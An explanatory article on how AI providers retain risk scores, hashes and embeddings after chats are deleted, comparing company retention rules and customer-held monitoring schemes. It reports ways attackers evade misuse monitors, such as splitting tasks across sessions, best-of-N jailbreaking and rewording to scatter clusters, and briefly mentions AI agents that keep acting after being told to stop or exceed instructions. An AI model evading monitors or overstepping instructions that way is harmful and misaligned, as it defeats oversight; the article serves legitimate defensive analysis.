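# Keeping Risk Signals After Deleting AI Conversations

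## What is kept when an AI conversation is deleted

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scan users' conversations with their models for fraud, malware, weapons work, child abuse material and other breaches of their usage rules. The scans produce data, typically a category of harm with a severity or probability. Providers can store this data separately from the conversation, so it can remain after the user deletes the chat. For example, a database might still link the user's account to a fraud flag and the date it was made.

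A *risk signal* is stored data computed from a conversation to indicate possible misuse. Some providers keep risk signals for years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer use of its Claude models, sets limits of two years for a flagged chat and seven years for the safety scores computed from it. People disagree about whether providers should keep risk signals this long, and part of the disagreement is technical because it depends on what the signals contain.

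### From one message to an account score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email in a bank's name, telling customers to reset their passwords. The provider runs the request through a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect specific types of violation, with several running at once while the main conversation continues.

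The result is a *classifier output*, meaning the category, severity or probability that the model assigns to a prompt, a response or a whole session. Microsoft's content filter for the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud is coarse, with four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels. The bank email fits none of those categories, so a provider that wants to detect phishing also needs a fraud classifier. In this example, the provider has one, and it returns "fraud" at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3.

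When a classifier picks up signs of spam or malware, the provider can act immediately. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. The provider can instead let the message through and log the classifier's output, since one odd email is weak evidence on its own.

The log is where the account comes in. Microsoft feeds its labels into a further stage of abuse monitoring, which scores patterns such as how often harmful content turns up and how severe it is. For a related Azure feature, one that ranks a business customer's own end users, Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, gave the recipe in a line: a user's abuse score is a weighted combination of all the labels, across every harm category and every model that produced them. In its simplest form that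 is

$$S = \sum_i w_{c_i} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of flag $i$ and $w_{c_i}$ is the weight for its category. The system then picks out every user above a threshold, or the top few on the list.

Qiyang published no weights, so this example uses invented ones, 1 for fraud and 0.5 for spam. An account with three fraud flags at level 2 and four spam flags at level 1 scores 3 × 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 8. If the threshold is 9, nothing happens until the bank email adds 2, which puts the account on a review list. This running total is an *account-level risk score*. It is a blunt measure, because sixteen spam flags at level 1 and no fraud flags would also total 8.

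Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. It does this to watch for cyber misuse and for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A written summary is hard to classify because the provider computes it from the conversation, as it does a score, but anyone who reads it learns roughly what the user asked for.

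OpenAI's enforcement can end in a warning, a restriction or a ban. In choosing among them, OpenAI considers both severity and past or repeat violations, so earlier flags affect what happens after a new one.

Now the user deletes the conversation, and suppose the provider erases its own copy of the text as well. This could remain:

| Field | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Account code | A-58213 |
| Date | 14 October 2026 |
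| Harm category | Fraud (phishing) |
| Severity | 2 on a scale of 0 to 3 |
| Classifier version | fraud-4.1 |
| Action taken | Warning shown |

The record is invented, but similar ones exist. Microsoft built a dashboard for Azure customers that lists, for each potentially abusive user, a code, an abuse score between 0 and 1, its recent trend, the evaluation date, and counts and ratios of abusive requests by category. None of these fields contains text the user typed.

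Deletion removes everything that would settle whether the flag was right. A bank's security trainer writing a fake phishing email for a staff drill could leave the same six-field record as a fraudster. The trainer's flag would be a *false positive*, legitimate activity wrongly flagged as misuse, and nothing in the record would show it. The version number helps a little. If the provider later finds that fraud-4.1 kept flagging security trainers, it can pull every record that version produced and discount or erase them all. But it can't run a better classifier on the original message, because that has been deleted.

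### Four kinds of data that can remain

Scores and labels, like those in the sample record, preserve a past judgement about the type, severity and timing of harm, but not the grounds for it. How much survives also depends on how much detail the provider stores. If it keeps one record per message, an analyst can see that five fraud flags fell in a single week, which a running total of 8 would not show.

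A *hash* is a fixed-length code that a program computes from data. Identical inputs always give the same code, and there is no direct way to turn the code back into the input. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. So a hash preserves the ability to recognise an exact copy and is useless for near-misses. (Image-matching systems often use a looser kind of hash that tolerates resizing and similar changes.)

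Providers can hash identifiers or content. A provider that bans an account could keep a hash of its phone number and check new sign-ups against it, without holding a readable list of banned numbers. Short inputs such as phone numbers call for a *keyed hash*, which mixes a secret key into the computation so that only the key holder can recompute and match the codes. If the hashes were made without a key, anyone who obtained the list could hash every possible phone number and see which ones match. Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a use of text hashes unrelated to safety, in a diagnostic tool for caching (the reuse of prompt text that the model has already processed). The tool briefly keeps a fingerprint made of hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next,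 and it stores neither the prompt nor the reply.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The bank email and a message in a courier's name asking for card details share few words, but their embeddings would probably be close. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse monitor that uses this property. The monitor computes an embedding for each new request and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from any account. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

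An embedding preserves a conversation's topic and much of its meaning, but doesn't store the exact wording in readable form. How much of the text somebody could reconstruct from the embedding is a separate technical question. Matching conversations by similarity of meaning is also not completely reliable. After six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, Brown and colleagues found that renaming files or switching vocabulary could scatter one attack across several nearby clusters and delay its review.

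A provider can also keep usage features, which are mostly times and counts, such as 340 requests between two and four in the morning, six of them flagged. Anthropic compares signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity with typical patterns of use. OpenAI treats usage statistics and other metadata that contain no customer content as a separate class, "system data". Its promise to store a customer's content in a chosen region does not cover that class. Usage features show when and how much an account was used but not what it was used for, so a burst of requests at night could come from a script that probes other people's servers or from a student with a deadline.

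Such features are usually stored under a code instead of a name. Microsoft tells Azure customers to identify each end user by a GUID, a long machine-generated identifier, and to keep sensitive personal information out of that field. This data is *pseudonymised*, meaning that codes have replaced the direct identifiers, but someone with additional information, here the customer's table of users and codes, can link them back to a person. Data is *anonymous* if nobody can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used. A total such as "4,112 fraud flags across all accounts in October" would normally be anonymous.

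That total doesn't help the provider decide what to do about account A-58213. To connect a new flag with old ones, the provider needs a code that stays the same across records and can be traced to an account it can restrict. A safety team can publish anonymous statistics, but it can't use them to restrict an account. The legal test for personal data is more complicated than these definitions, but anonymity and enforcement already conflict in practice because enforcement needs a traceable code.

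### Why a provider wants the record at all

A classifier that scores one conversation can use only the evidence in that conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this limitation matters by splitting two harmful tasks into steps that look innocent separately and giving the steps to nine models in three ways. With all the steps in one prompt, the models supplied at least half the components of the harmful result in 18.7% of runs. The rate rose to 26% when the steps were spread over successive turns of one conversation, and to 37.4% when each step had a fresh session. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise, so this weakness is found in many current models but is not inevitable.

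They then compared ways of detecting these attacks on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while their detector, Magnet, caught 75.0% with the same underlying model. After each session, Magnet records a yes or no for each item on an expert-written list of capabilities, such as whether the session produced a login form or code that sends email. It merges these records for each user, keeping every yes. Magnet flags the user once the merged record covers a set share of the capabilities that a known attack requires.

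Isak and Dressman argue against keeping a single running score, because harmless traffic dilutes the rare suspicious item and nobody can tell in advance which innocent-looking item will matter. A row of yes-or-no answers contains no text, which gives some support to the idea of deleting the conversation and keeping only signals. The strength of that support is unclear, because the simulated attackers stayed on one user ID and the experts had written down the components of each attack beforehand.

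Real attackers can open more accounts, which leaves very little evidence in each one for an account-level score to add up. Brown and colleagues point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers pursued thirty targets by splitting the work into small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or checking credentials. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At that error rate, the best monitor that scored each conversation separately caught 55%.

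The clusters hold suspicious text as well as scores and embeddings, and a language model reads the related requests side by side before the monitor flags anyone. So although the improvement is real, it isn't evidence for keeping only the signals.

Providers give similar reasons for keeping data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company keeps text from its most capable models for 30 days. It cites state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Hundreds of nearly identical embeddings from one account in an hour would be enough to detect the jailbreaking without any text, but an espionage campaign disguised as routine IT work would probably be much harder to recognise from numbers.

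### What "deleted" can mean

To chatbot users, deleting a conversation usually means that it disappears from the history in their sidebar. In Claude's consumer products, this happens immediately. A chatbot provider's servers may still hold the text afterward.

Deletion from back-end storage takes longer. Anthropic may take up to 30 days to delete consumer chats, and OpenAI removes some kinds of stored objects from its servers 30 days after a developer deletes them. Providers can keep flagged material longer. They may also hold content in more than one place. OpenAI keeps separate abuse monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses, and metadata derived from them, including classifier outputs.

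Business customers can negotiate *zero data retention* (ZDR), contract terms under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions. Under ZDR, Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also withholds ZDR from its most capable models unless it expressly authorises an exemption. ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

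A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement covers prompts and responses, but not what the provider computes from them. Under such an agreement, Anthropic "still retains User Safety classifier results" to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from the abuse logs of ZDR customers, and lists classifier outputs separately from content. A provider could therefore keep a record very similar to the sample record for a conversation it never stored.

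Two newer schemes keep the text, but not with the provider. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which a ZDR customer's prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A month later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar scheme, in which flags go straight to the customer's own reviewers. Anthropic says it wants stored text because it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data at once. In both schemes the provider can truthfully say that it has not kept the conversation, although a copy exists and the provider's software reads it.

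### Three views

Some people think a provider can erase the text promptly and keep only the risk scores, which would still let it connect a slowly developing pattern to an account. Others think the text must be kept for a time, because scores lose the context that distinguishes a trainer from a fraudster, and nobody can recheck a score without the text. A third view is that the signals should be deleted too, since a fraud flag is still a record about someone, may be false, and comes from a conversation the user asked to delete. Company practice doesn't match these views neatly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30 days of stored text with OpenAI's narrow safety signal, but OpenAI's design also depends on stored text, kept by the customer or locked with the customer's keys. The disagreements are both legal and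 factual: whether a risk signal is personal data and may be kept after a deletion request, what a hash or an embedding reveals to whoever obtains it, how much misuse the scores still catch without the text, and how a banned user could contest a score when nobody has the conversation it came from.

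## The view that scores can be kept for years once the text is gone

The main argument for keeping scores is that a score reveals far less than the conversation behind it. Suppose the provider in the phishing example sorts flags into eight categories of harm and four levels of severity. There are then 32 possible combinations, so the category and severity of one flag carry at most five bits of information (log₂ 32 = 5). A 2,000-word conversation has roughly 12,000 characters, which may include a client's name, a diagnosis or unreleased source code. If the transcripts are gone, someone who broke into the database of scores would learn that account A-58213 had once drawn a fraud flag, but couldn't read the conversation. Once the text is fully deleted, the provider also can't hand it over under a court order, and curious employees can't read it.

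A score of only five bits can still do harm. For example, "self-harm, severity 3" next to a person's name is sensitive, so the argument for keeping scores for years is stronger for a spam flag than for a flag about someone's health.

Low storage cost is a weak argument for keeping scores after the text is deleted, because text is cheap to store too. Ten million scores at 100 bytes each fit in a gigabyte, and the text of that many conversations would take about 120 gigabytes. The larger costs of keeping text come from securing it and dealing with demands for it.

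The case for keeping scores is stronger for repeated violations. An *observation window* is the length of past activity that a monitoring system can use when it judges an account. If a user asks for a phishing kit once every two months, a 30-day window never covers more than one request, while a seven-year window covers up to 42. If scores can supply that history, the provider can delete the text early.

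Some providers already act on a result without looking at the text. Under Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, OpenAI can use the signal it receives to decide whether enforcement is necessary. In a smaller example, when a customer fine-tunes a model on its Azure cloud, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses and logs only whether it is deployable. Both examples support acting on a result alone, but they are weaker support for relying on one years later, since OpenAI's signal comes from software that still has access to the customer's text.

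### Anthropic's two years and seven years

Anthropic's published retention periods are the closest match to this view. For flagged consumer chats, the limit is two years for text and seven years for scores. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* applies the same limits to the API and workplace products.

Under those limits, Anthropic could keep the text of the 14 October 2026 bank email until October 2028 and its score until October 2033. For the last five years it would have only the score, so if the user appealed in 2030, nobody at the company could read the disputed message. Deleting the chat wouldn't change these dates, because the flag overrides the usual 30-day deletion from back-end storage.

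Both periods are maximums. Anthropic doesn't publish what event starts each period, or whether a new flag extends how long an old score is kept. It also reserves the right to keep chats for as long as the law requires or as long as it needs them to combat violations.

Anthropic keeps text longer for the people the scores are about. A flag can extend how long an API prompt is kept from 30 days to two years. The users whose text is deleted early are mostly those the classifiers never flagged, and they have no violations to record. Anthropic's scheme is a compromise in which reviewers can check a score against the conversation for two years but not for the next five. Only those five years follow the view described here.

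### How the wording changed

An older version of Anthropic's retention article described a broader practice of keeping classification scores for seven years "for all products", with no mention of a flag. That version is undated, but the products it lists suggest it is from around 2024. Read literally, it covered every user, so if someone asked about the safe dose of a painkiller and scored 0.02 for self-harm, Anthropic would have kept that score for seven years.

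The current articles apply the seven-year retention period to flagged chats. Anthropic's consumer article already had this narrower wording in October 2025.

Meanwhile, Anthropic lengthened the period for keeping business customers' text. Its *Data input controls and audit*, which has the same "for all products" rule for scores, gave a 90-day limit for commercial prompts that might break the usage rules. The limit is now two years, which was already the maximum for consumer text. If long-lived scores were a good substitute for text, one might expect the period for text to shrink, but it grew while the maximum for scores stayed at seven years. This is only mild evidence that Anthropic finds scores insufficient, because its articles give no reason for the increase.

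The narrower rule for scores is better for privacy but worse for detection. If an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking steps, as in Isak and Dressman's tests, and no step is flagged, the current wording gives no basis for keeping any of the scores for seven years. The older rule would have kept all of them, along with the scores of every harmless user.

The rules are less clear for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps classifier results under those agreements but doesn't say for how long, and it doesn't limit the practice to flagged chats. In an older version of that article, the paragraph defining the arrangement covered only prompts and completions and did not mention classifier results. The flag condition and the seven-year limit may apply to ZDR customers too. On a literal reading they don't, so a customer who negotiated for less storage could have scores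 on file for more of its traffic than an ordinary customer.

### OpenAI's 30-day logs

Under its API terms, OpenAI stores text and classifier outputs in the same abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days by default. It can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. It sets no upper limit for those cases.

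OpenAI considers repeat violations when it decides whether to warn or ban someone, but under a strict 30-day limit it would have records of only the most recent ones. A record of a violation from last year must therefore fall under the exception or be kept outside these logs, and the terms don't make clear which.

Zero data retention excludes "customer content" from the logs and makes the API ignore a developer's request to store a response. It does not cover features that need stored data to work, such as saved conversations. A related option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also excludes customer content from the logs but does not change the storage settings.

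Neither option settles what happens to classifier outputs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it deletes or keeps them for ZDR customers. It more likely keeps them, because the terms exclude only customer content. OpenAI's August announcement also suggests this, since it compares the new scheme's signals to those its existing safety systems already produce. But each customer's services agreement defines "customer content", and a definition broad enough to include derived data would exclude the outputs too. A ZDR customer who wants certainty would need a contract that specifies how classifier outputs are handled.

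### Google, Microsoft and Mistral

Other large providers publish less about scores than about text. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations. It may log the prompts behind suspicious activity on its cloud platform for up to 90 days. The French company Mistral AI keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 rolling days to monitor abuse, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) sets out the company's role in automated moderation.

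| Service | Text kept to check for abuse | Scores and other classifier results | Under ZDR or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer and commercial | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if flagged | Commercial only: results kept, no period given |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default | Content excluded, results not settled |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | No period given | Not covered in its abuse policy |
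| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | No period given | No prompt logging by default under a master agreement, results not settled |
| Microsoft Azure | Samples for human review, no period given | No period given | Text not stored, automated review may continue |
| Mistral API | 30 rolling days | No period given | Text not stored, abuse monitoring excepted in the March 2026 terms |

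The table gives the standard rules. Several companies have separate rules for their most capable models, including 30 days of text storage at Anthropic and an option for customers to store that text themselves.

Google has a separate rule for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days and process them into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words that overlaps with the next, so "reset your password today" yields "reset your password" and "your password today". Two texts that share many shingles probably share passages. Google doesn't publish how it anonymises the shingles, or whether it keeps them longer than the logs. Customers have to take several steps to get zero retention on Google's cloud, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data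 retention*.

Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that Microsoft's privacy page had a sentence in September 2024 about storing prompts for up to 30 days, and that the sentence had since disappeared. Approved customers can now have Microsoft switch off text storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can restrict a customer for severe or recurring abuse. To recognise abuse as recurring, the system presumably needs some trace of the earlier incidents, even if only a count. Microsoft also warns these customers that detection may be less accurate without human review, which weakens the case for relying on automated results alone.

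Mistral's terms come closest to switching the scoring off. Its March 2026 addendum made the company a *controller* for automated moderation, which in EU law means the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. The addendum made an exception for abuse monitoring on the API when a customer had activated zero data retention (ZDR). Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* covers inputs and outputs and doesn't mention moderation results, but if the monitoring stops, there should be no new scores. For customers without ZDR, Mistral gives no retention period for moderation results, although it gives one for other small records, such as five years for a user's name after the account closes.

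Among these companies, only Anthropic openly commits to keeping scores for years after deleting the text. The others may do the same or delete scores within weeks, and their customers can't tell which from the standard terms.

### The comparison with email and card fraud

Defenders of long-lived scores can point to industries that have used reputation for decades. A mail server can check a sender's internet address against blocklists and look at how often recipients marked earlier mail from the same domain as spam, without needing copies of that mail. Card issuers similarly score each payment against the cardholder's past behaviour before approving it.

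Microsoft's abuse score works in a similar way, and it also rises with signs of intent such as repeated attempts to get past the model's safeguards. If a mail provider can block a domain based on its history, it seems odd to forbid an AI provider from keeping a record that an account has asked for phishing emails nine times.

The comparison works for detection but is weaker when the score is wrong. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge disputes it, and a recipient who finds a wanted message in the spam folder can move it out. These corrections come from people who know what happened, and they feed back into the system. An AI classifier rarely gets such corrections. The bank's security trainer may never learn that the practice email was flagged, so the error can stay in the record until the score expires.

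Fraud teams also tend to keep the evidence. A bank keeps the amount, merchant and date of a payment long after scoring it, and those details are most of what an investigator would want to see. A spam message normally still exists in somebody's mailbox. These systems show that a summary can guide a quick decision, but they aren't much of a precedent for destroying what it summarizes.

Email reputation is also mostly about recent behaviour, and a sender who cleans up a mailing list can usually recover. One simple way to build this into an account score is to halve a flag's weight at regular intervals:

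$$w(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $t$ is the flag's age and $h$ is its half-life. With a half-life of six months, a seven-year-old flag has passed through 14 half-lives and keeps about 0.006% of its original weight. There would be almost no point in storing it. If the weight never falls, a mistake from 2026 counts as much in 2033 as a fresh violation does. A seven-year period therefore makes sense only if old flags fade slowly or not at all, or if the provider keeps them for some other purpose, such as investigating a serious case. None of the terms in the table describes how flags age.

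A mistake also matters more when the record is small. A bulk sender may send a million messages a week, so a few mistaken complaints barely change its reputation. An AI account might have only three flags in its whole history, so a single false one would make a third of its record wrong.

### What the providers don't publish

The argument that scores expose little depends on what a "score" contains, and Anthropic's retention articles don't define the term. It could be a single probability or a list of categories with dates. The ZDR article refers to "classifier results", which might be broader. Neither retention article makes clear whether the summaries Anthropic writes for its monitoring fall under the two-year limit, the seven-year limit or another rule. A summary kept for seven years would undo much of the privacy benefit of deleting the text.

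The providers' terms are also vague about how detailed the stored scores are. A provider could store one result for each message, conversation or account, and record severity on a four-step scale or to three decimal places. More detailed records preserve more of a pattern but also reveal more about the person. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) advised companies buying AI services to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

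Anthropic and Microsoft publish rules for access to text. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to access the conversations it retains from its most capable models. They must use a controlled path, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and a secure workstation to open a customer's prompts. Neither company publishes comparable rules for scores, so a customer can't tell whether a seven-year-old fraud flag is visible to a few investigators or to anyone who handles a support ticket.

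## The view that the text must also survive somewhere for a time

Anthropic commits more openly than its rivals to keeping scores for years, yet it also insists that text from its most capable models be kept somewhere for 30 days. It argues that a classifier that scores one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the same problem in a briefing reported by Axios. She imagined someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. A security engineer might ask either question in ordinary work, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

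Suppose a classifier scores both conversations 0 for cyber misuse, and the provider deletes the text and keeps the two zeros. The user's record is now identical to that of someone who asked for two soup recipes, and no later analysis of the scores can separate them. More generally, if $f$ is the scoring function and conversations $a$ and $b$ get the same score, any rule $h$ that works only from scores must treat them alike, whatever other conversation $c$ comes with them:

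$$f(a) = f(b) \implies h(f(a), f(c)) = h(f(b), f(c))$$

A more sensitive classifier doesn't help much, because if it scored each question about the company's software at 0.2, it would give the same score to every engineer who asked the same thing.

More detailed signals help. A list of yes-or-no answers, like the one Isak and Dressman's detector stores, could record "asked about weaknesses" and "asked about detection tools" as separate items. But somebody has to choose the items before the conversations take place, while a provider can use stored text to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time. If a provider learns on 20 November that a criminal group always gives its malware the same odd file name, it can search the past month's text for that name, which it couldn't do with a database of scores.

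The order of events can also matter. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI worries that they may keep acting after someone tells them to stop. Deleting a folder of old files is harmless unless the user said "stop" two messages earlier, so a label on the deletion alone would not show the problem.

Anthropic has also seen criminals use credentials stolen from its business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The monitor therefore has to detect departures from the customer's normal use. If an insurer that uses Claude to summarise claims suddenly sends hundreds of requests at three in the morning, the timestamps alone would show the change. If the thief sends requests during office hours but asks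 about password databases, the monitor needs the text, or at least a topic label for every request. Credential theft therefore supports keeping signals about harmless traffic almost as much as it supports keeping text.

How long the text must be kept is still unsettled. Anthropic says only that detection needs "a meaningful period of time", and Help Net Security pointed out that this does not justify 30 days specifically. A patient attacker can spread the steps out so that no 30-day window contains them all. Scores kept for seven years would cover the whole attack, but every step might have scored zero.

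### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and outputs from its "covered models" be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Covered models are its Mythos-class models and any later ones it judges to have similar capabilities. By December there were six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic justifies the rule by citing the espionage, extortion and repeated jailbreak attempts described earlier, all of which take many requests.

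Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). To use a covered model in a workspace (a subdivision of their account), they had to turn on storage there, but they could keep ZDR in their other workspaces. Requests to Fable 5 from a workspace without storage returned an error message.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. Approved reviewers normally gain access only after an automated system flags something. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who accessed their data.

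Many regulated businesses still could not use the models. They told Anthropic that every new "trusted data vendor" creates a lot of work, because they have to notify their customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules about storage and audits. Some also hold privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among them.

Help Net Security concluded that customers objected to the reviewer, not to review itself. That fits the banks, which have long monitored their own staff, but not the ARC Prize Foundation, whose concern a better-qualified reviewer would not have resolved. The foundation tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose those questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article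 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The same article raises the risk that a court will demand stored text. In 2025 the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep logs due for deletion, including chats users had already erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. A business that accepted Anthropic's rule would lose that protection for 30 days at a time.

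Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, had a further complaint. Some had chosen it so that their data would stay with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which runs the service. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that the only permitted setting for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and possible human review. Three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had already turned sharing on to restore the zero-retention default.

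According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now stores and processes the retained text itself and does not share it with the models' developers. If a developer insists on human review, AWS can carry out the review itself, and the developer never receives the content. These terms resolve the complaint about data leaving AWS, but a company other than the customer still holds the text.

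In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It also called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. A company has little reason to invent a safety requirement that drives customers away, so the admission is decent evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, though the argument could still be wrong.

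On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic loosened it, announcing that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until a system that let them store the text themselves was ready. On Bedrock, that exemption runs through 31 December 2026. Anthropic has therefore let selected customers use very capable models for some months without the stored text it had described as essential. It may regard those customers as low-risk. But large businesses also have the credentials worth stealing, so the exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks on this scale can't be caught without 30 days of text.

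### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI accepts the argument for joint analysis but rejects Anthropic's original position on who should hold the text. It already ran automated checks on individual interactions for ZDR customers. Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August 2026, adds checks across related interactions.

For ZDR customers, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, such as "cyber misuse, high". Even after a flag, OpenAI's staff can't open the conversations unless the customer shares them, for instance in an appeal. The existing exception for images of suspected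 child sexual abuse still applies.

This design prevents OpenAI's employees from reading the text, but it can't keep the text from OpenAI's software. Wherever the conversations are stored, a program has to decrypt them before it can look for patterns. The scheme's privacy therefore depends on what that program does and who can change it.

Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a conference talk, names some tools that could provide a technical guarantee. Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. One tool is *confidential computing*, which runs a program in a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into. Another is *remote attestation*, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. OpenAI did not specify in its preview which of these Private Safety Processing uses,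 but a system that combined them could work as follows:

1. The monitoring program starts in the isolated hardware, which computes a hash of the program's code and signs it.
2. The customer's key server compares that hash with a list of programs the customer has approved.
3. If the hash is on the list, the key server releases the decryption key to the isolated hardware and nowhere else.
4. The program decrypts the conversations, analyses them together and sends out only a category and a severity.

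Software updates, which Tetali lists among the challenges, complicate the second step because any change to the program changes its hash. If the customer has to approve each new version, OpenAI can't respond quickly to a new kind of attack. If the customer agrees in advance to accept whatever OpenAI signs, OpenAI could ship a version that sends out more than it should, so the customer would again have to trust the company.

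Even a signal that small can reveal a lot, because whoever writes the classifier chooses the categories. A classifier that flags discussion of an unannounced merger would send no more data than one that flags malware, but a bank would mind it far more. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would build one, but customers could rule it out for themselves only if they could see the list of categories and check that the program follows it.

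OpenAI promised to start the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, a late November report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Only a small group of companies has access, and OpenAI has not announced a date for a wider launch. The white paper does not appear to be public as of early December.

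OpenAI's preview does not list harm categories or severity levels, or specify the length of the period over which the software can link interactions. It also does not specify where decryption takes place or how long OpenAI keeps a signal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about false positives beyond telling customers that they can investigate alerts themselves and appeal.

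On 25 November OpenAI began testing a companion feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. It uses confidential computing to isolate a customer's data while the model is running, whereas Private Safety Processing handles text kept after the reply. OpenAI groups the two under the name Private Intelligence, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). If both work as OpenAI describes, its staff could not read a customer's conversations at any stage and would learn about misuse mostly from the safety signals.

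### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened its own customer-held system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta on 23 November 2026. The 30-day requirement still applies, but customers can meet it by storing the data in their own cloud account. More than 100 customers, including large banks, helped with the design. Their support shows that the system suits big regulated companies. It is weak evidence about whether the monitoring catches attacks, because customers' security teams had little opportunity to measure that before the beta.

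Anthropic transfers each prompt and output to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The customer holds the encryption keys. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service then runs Anthropic's software to scan the stored text occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

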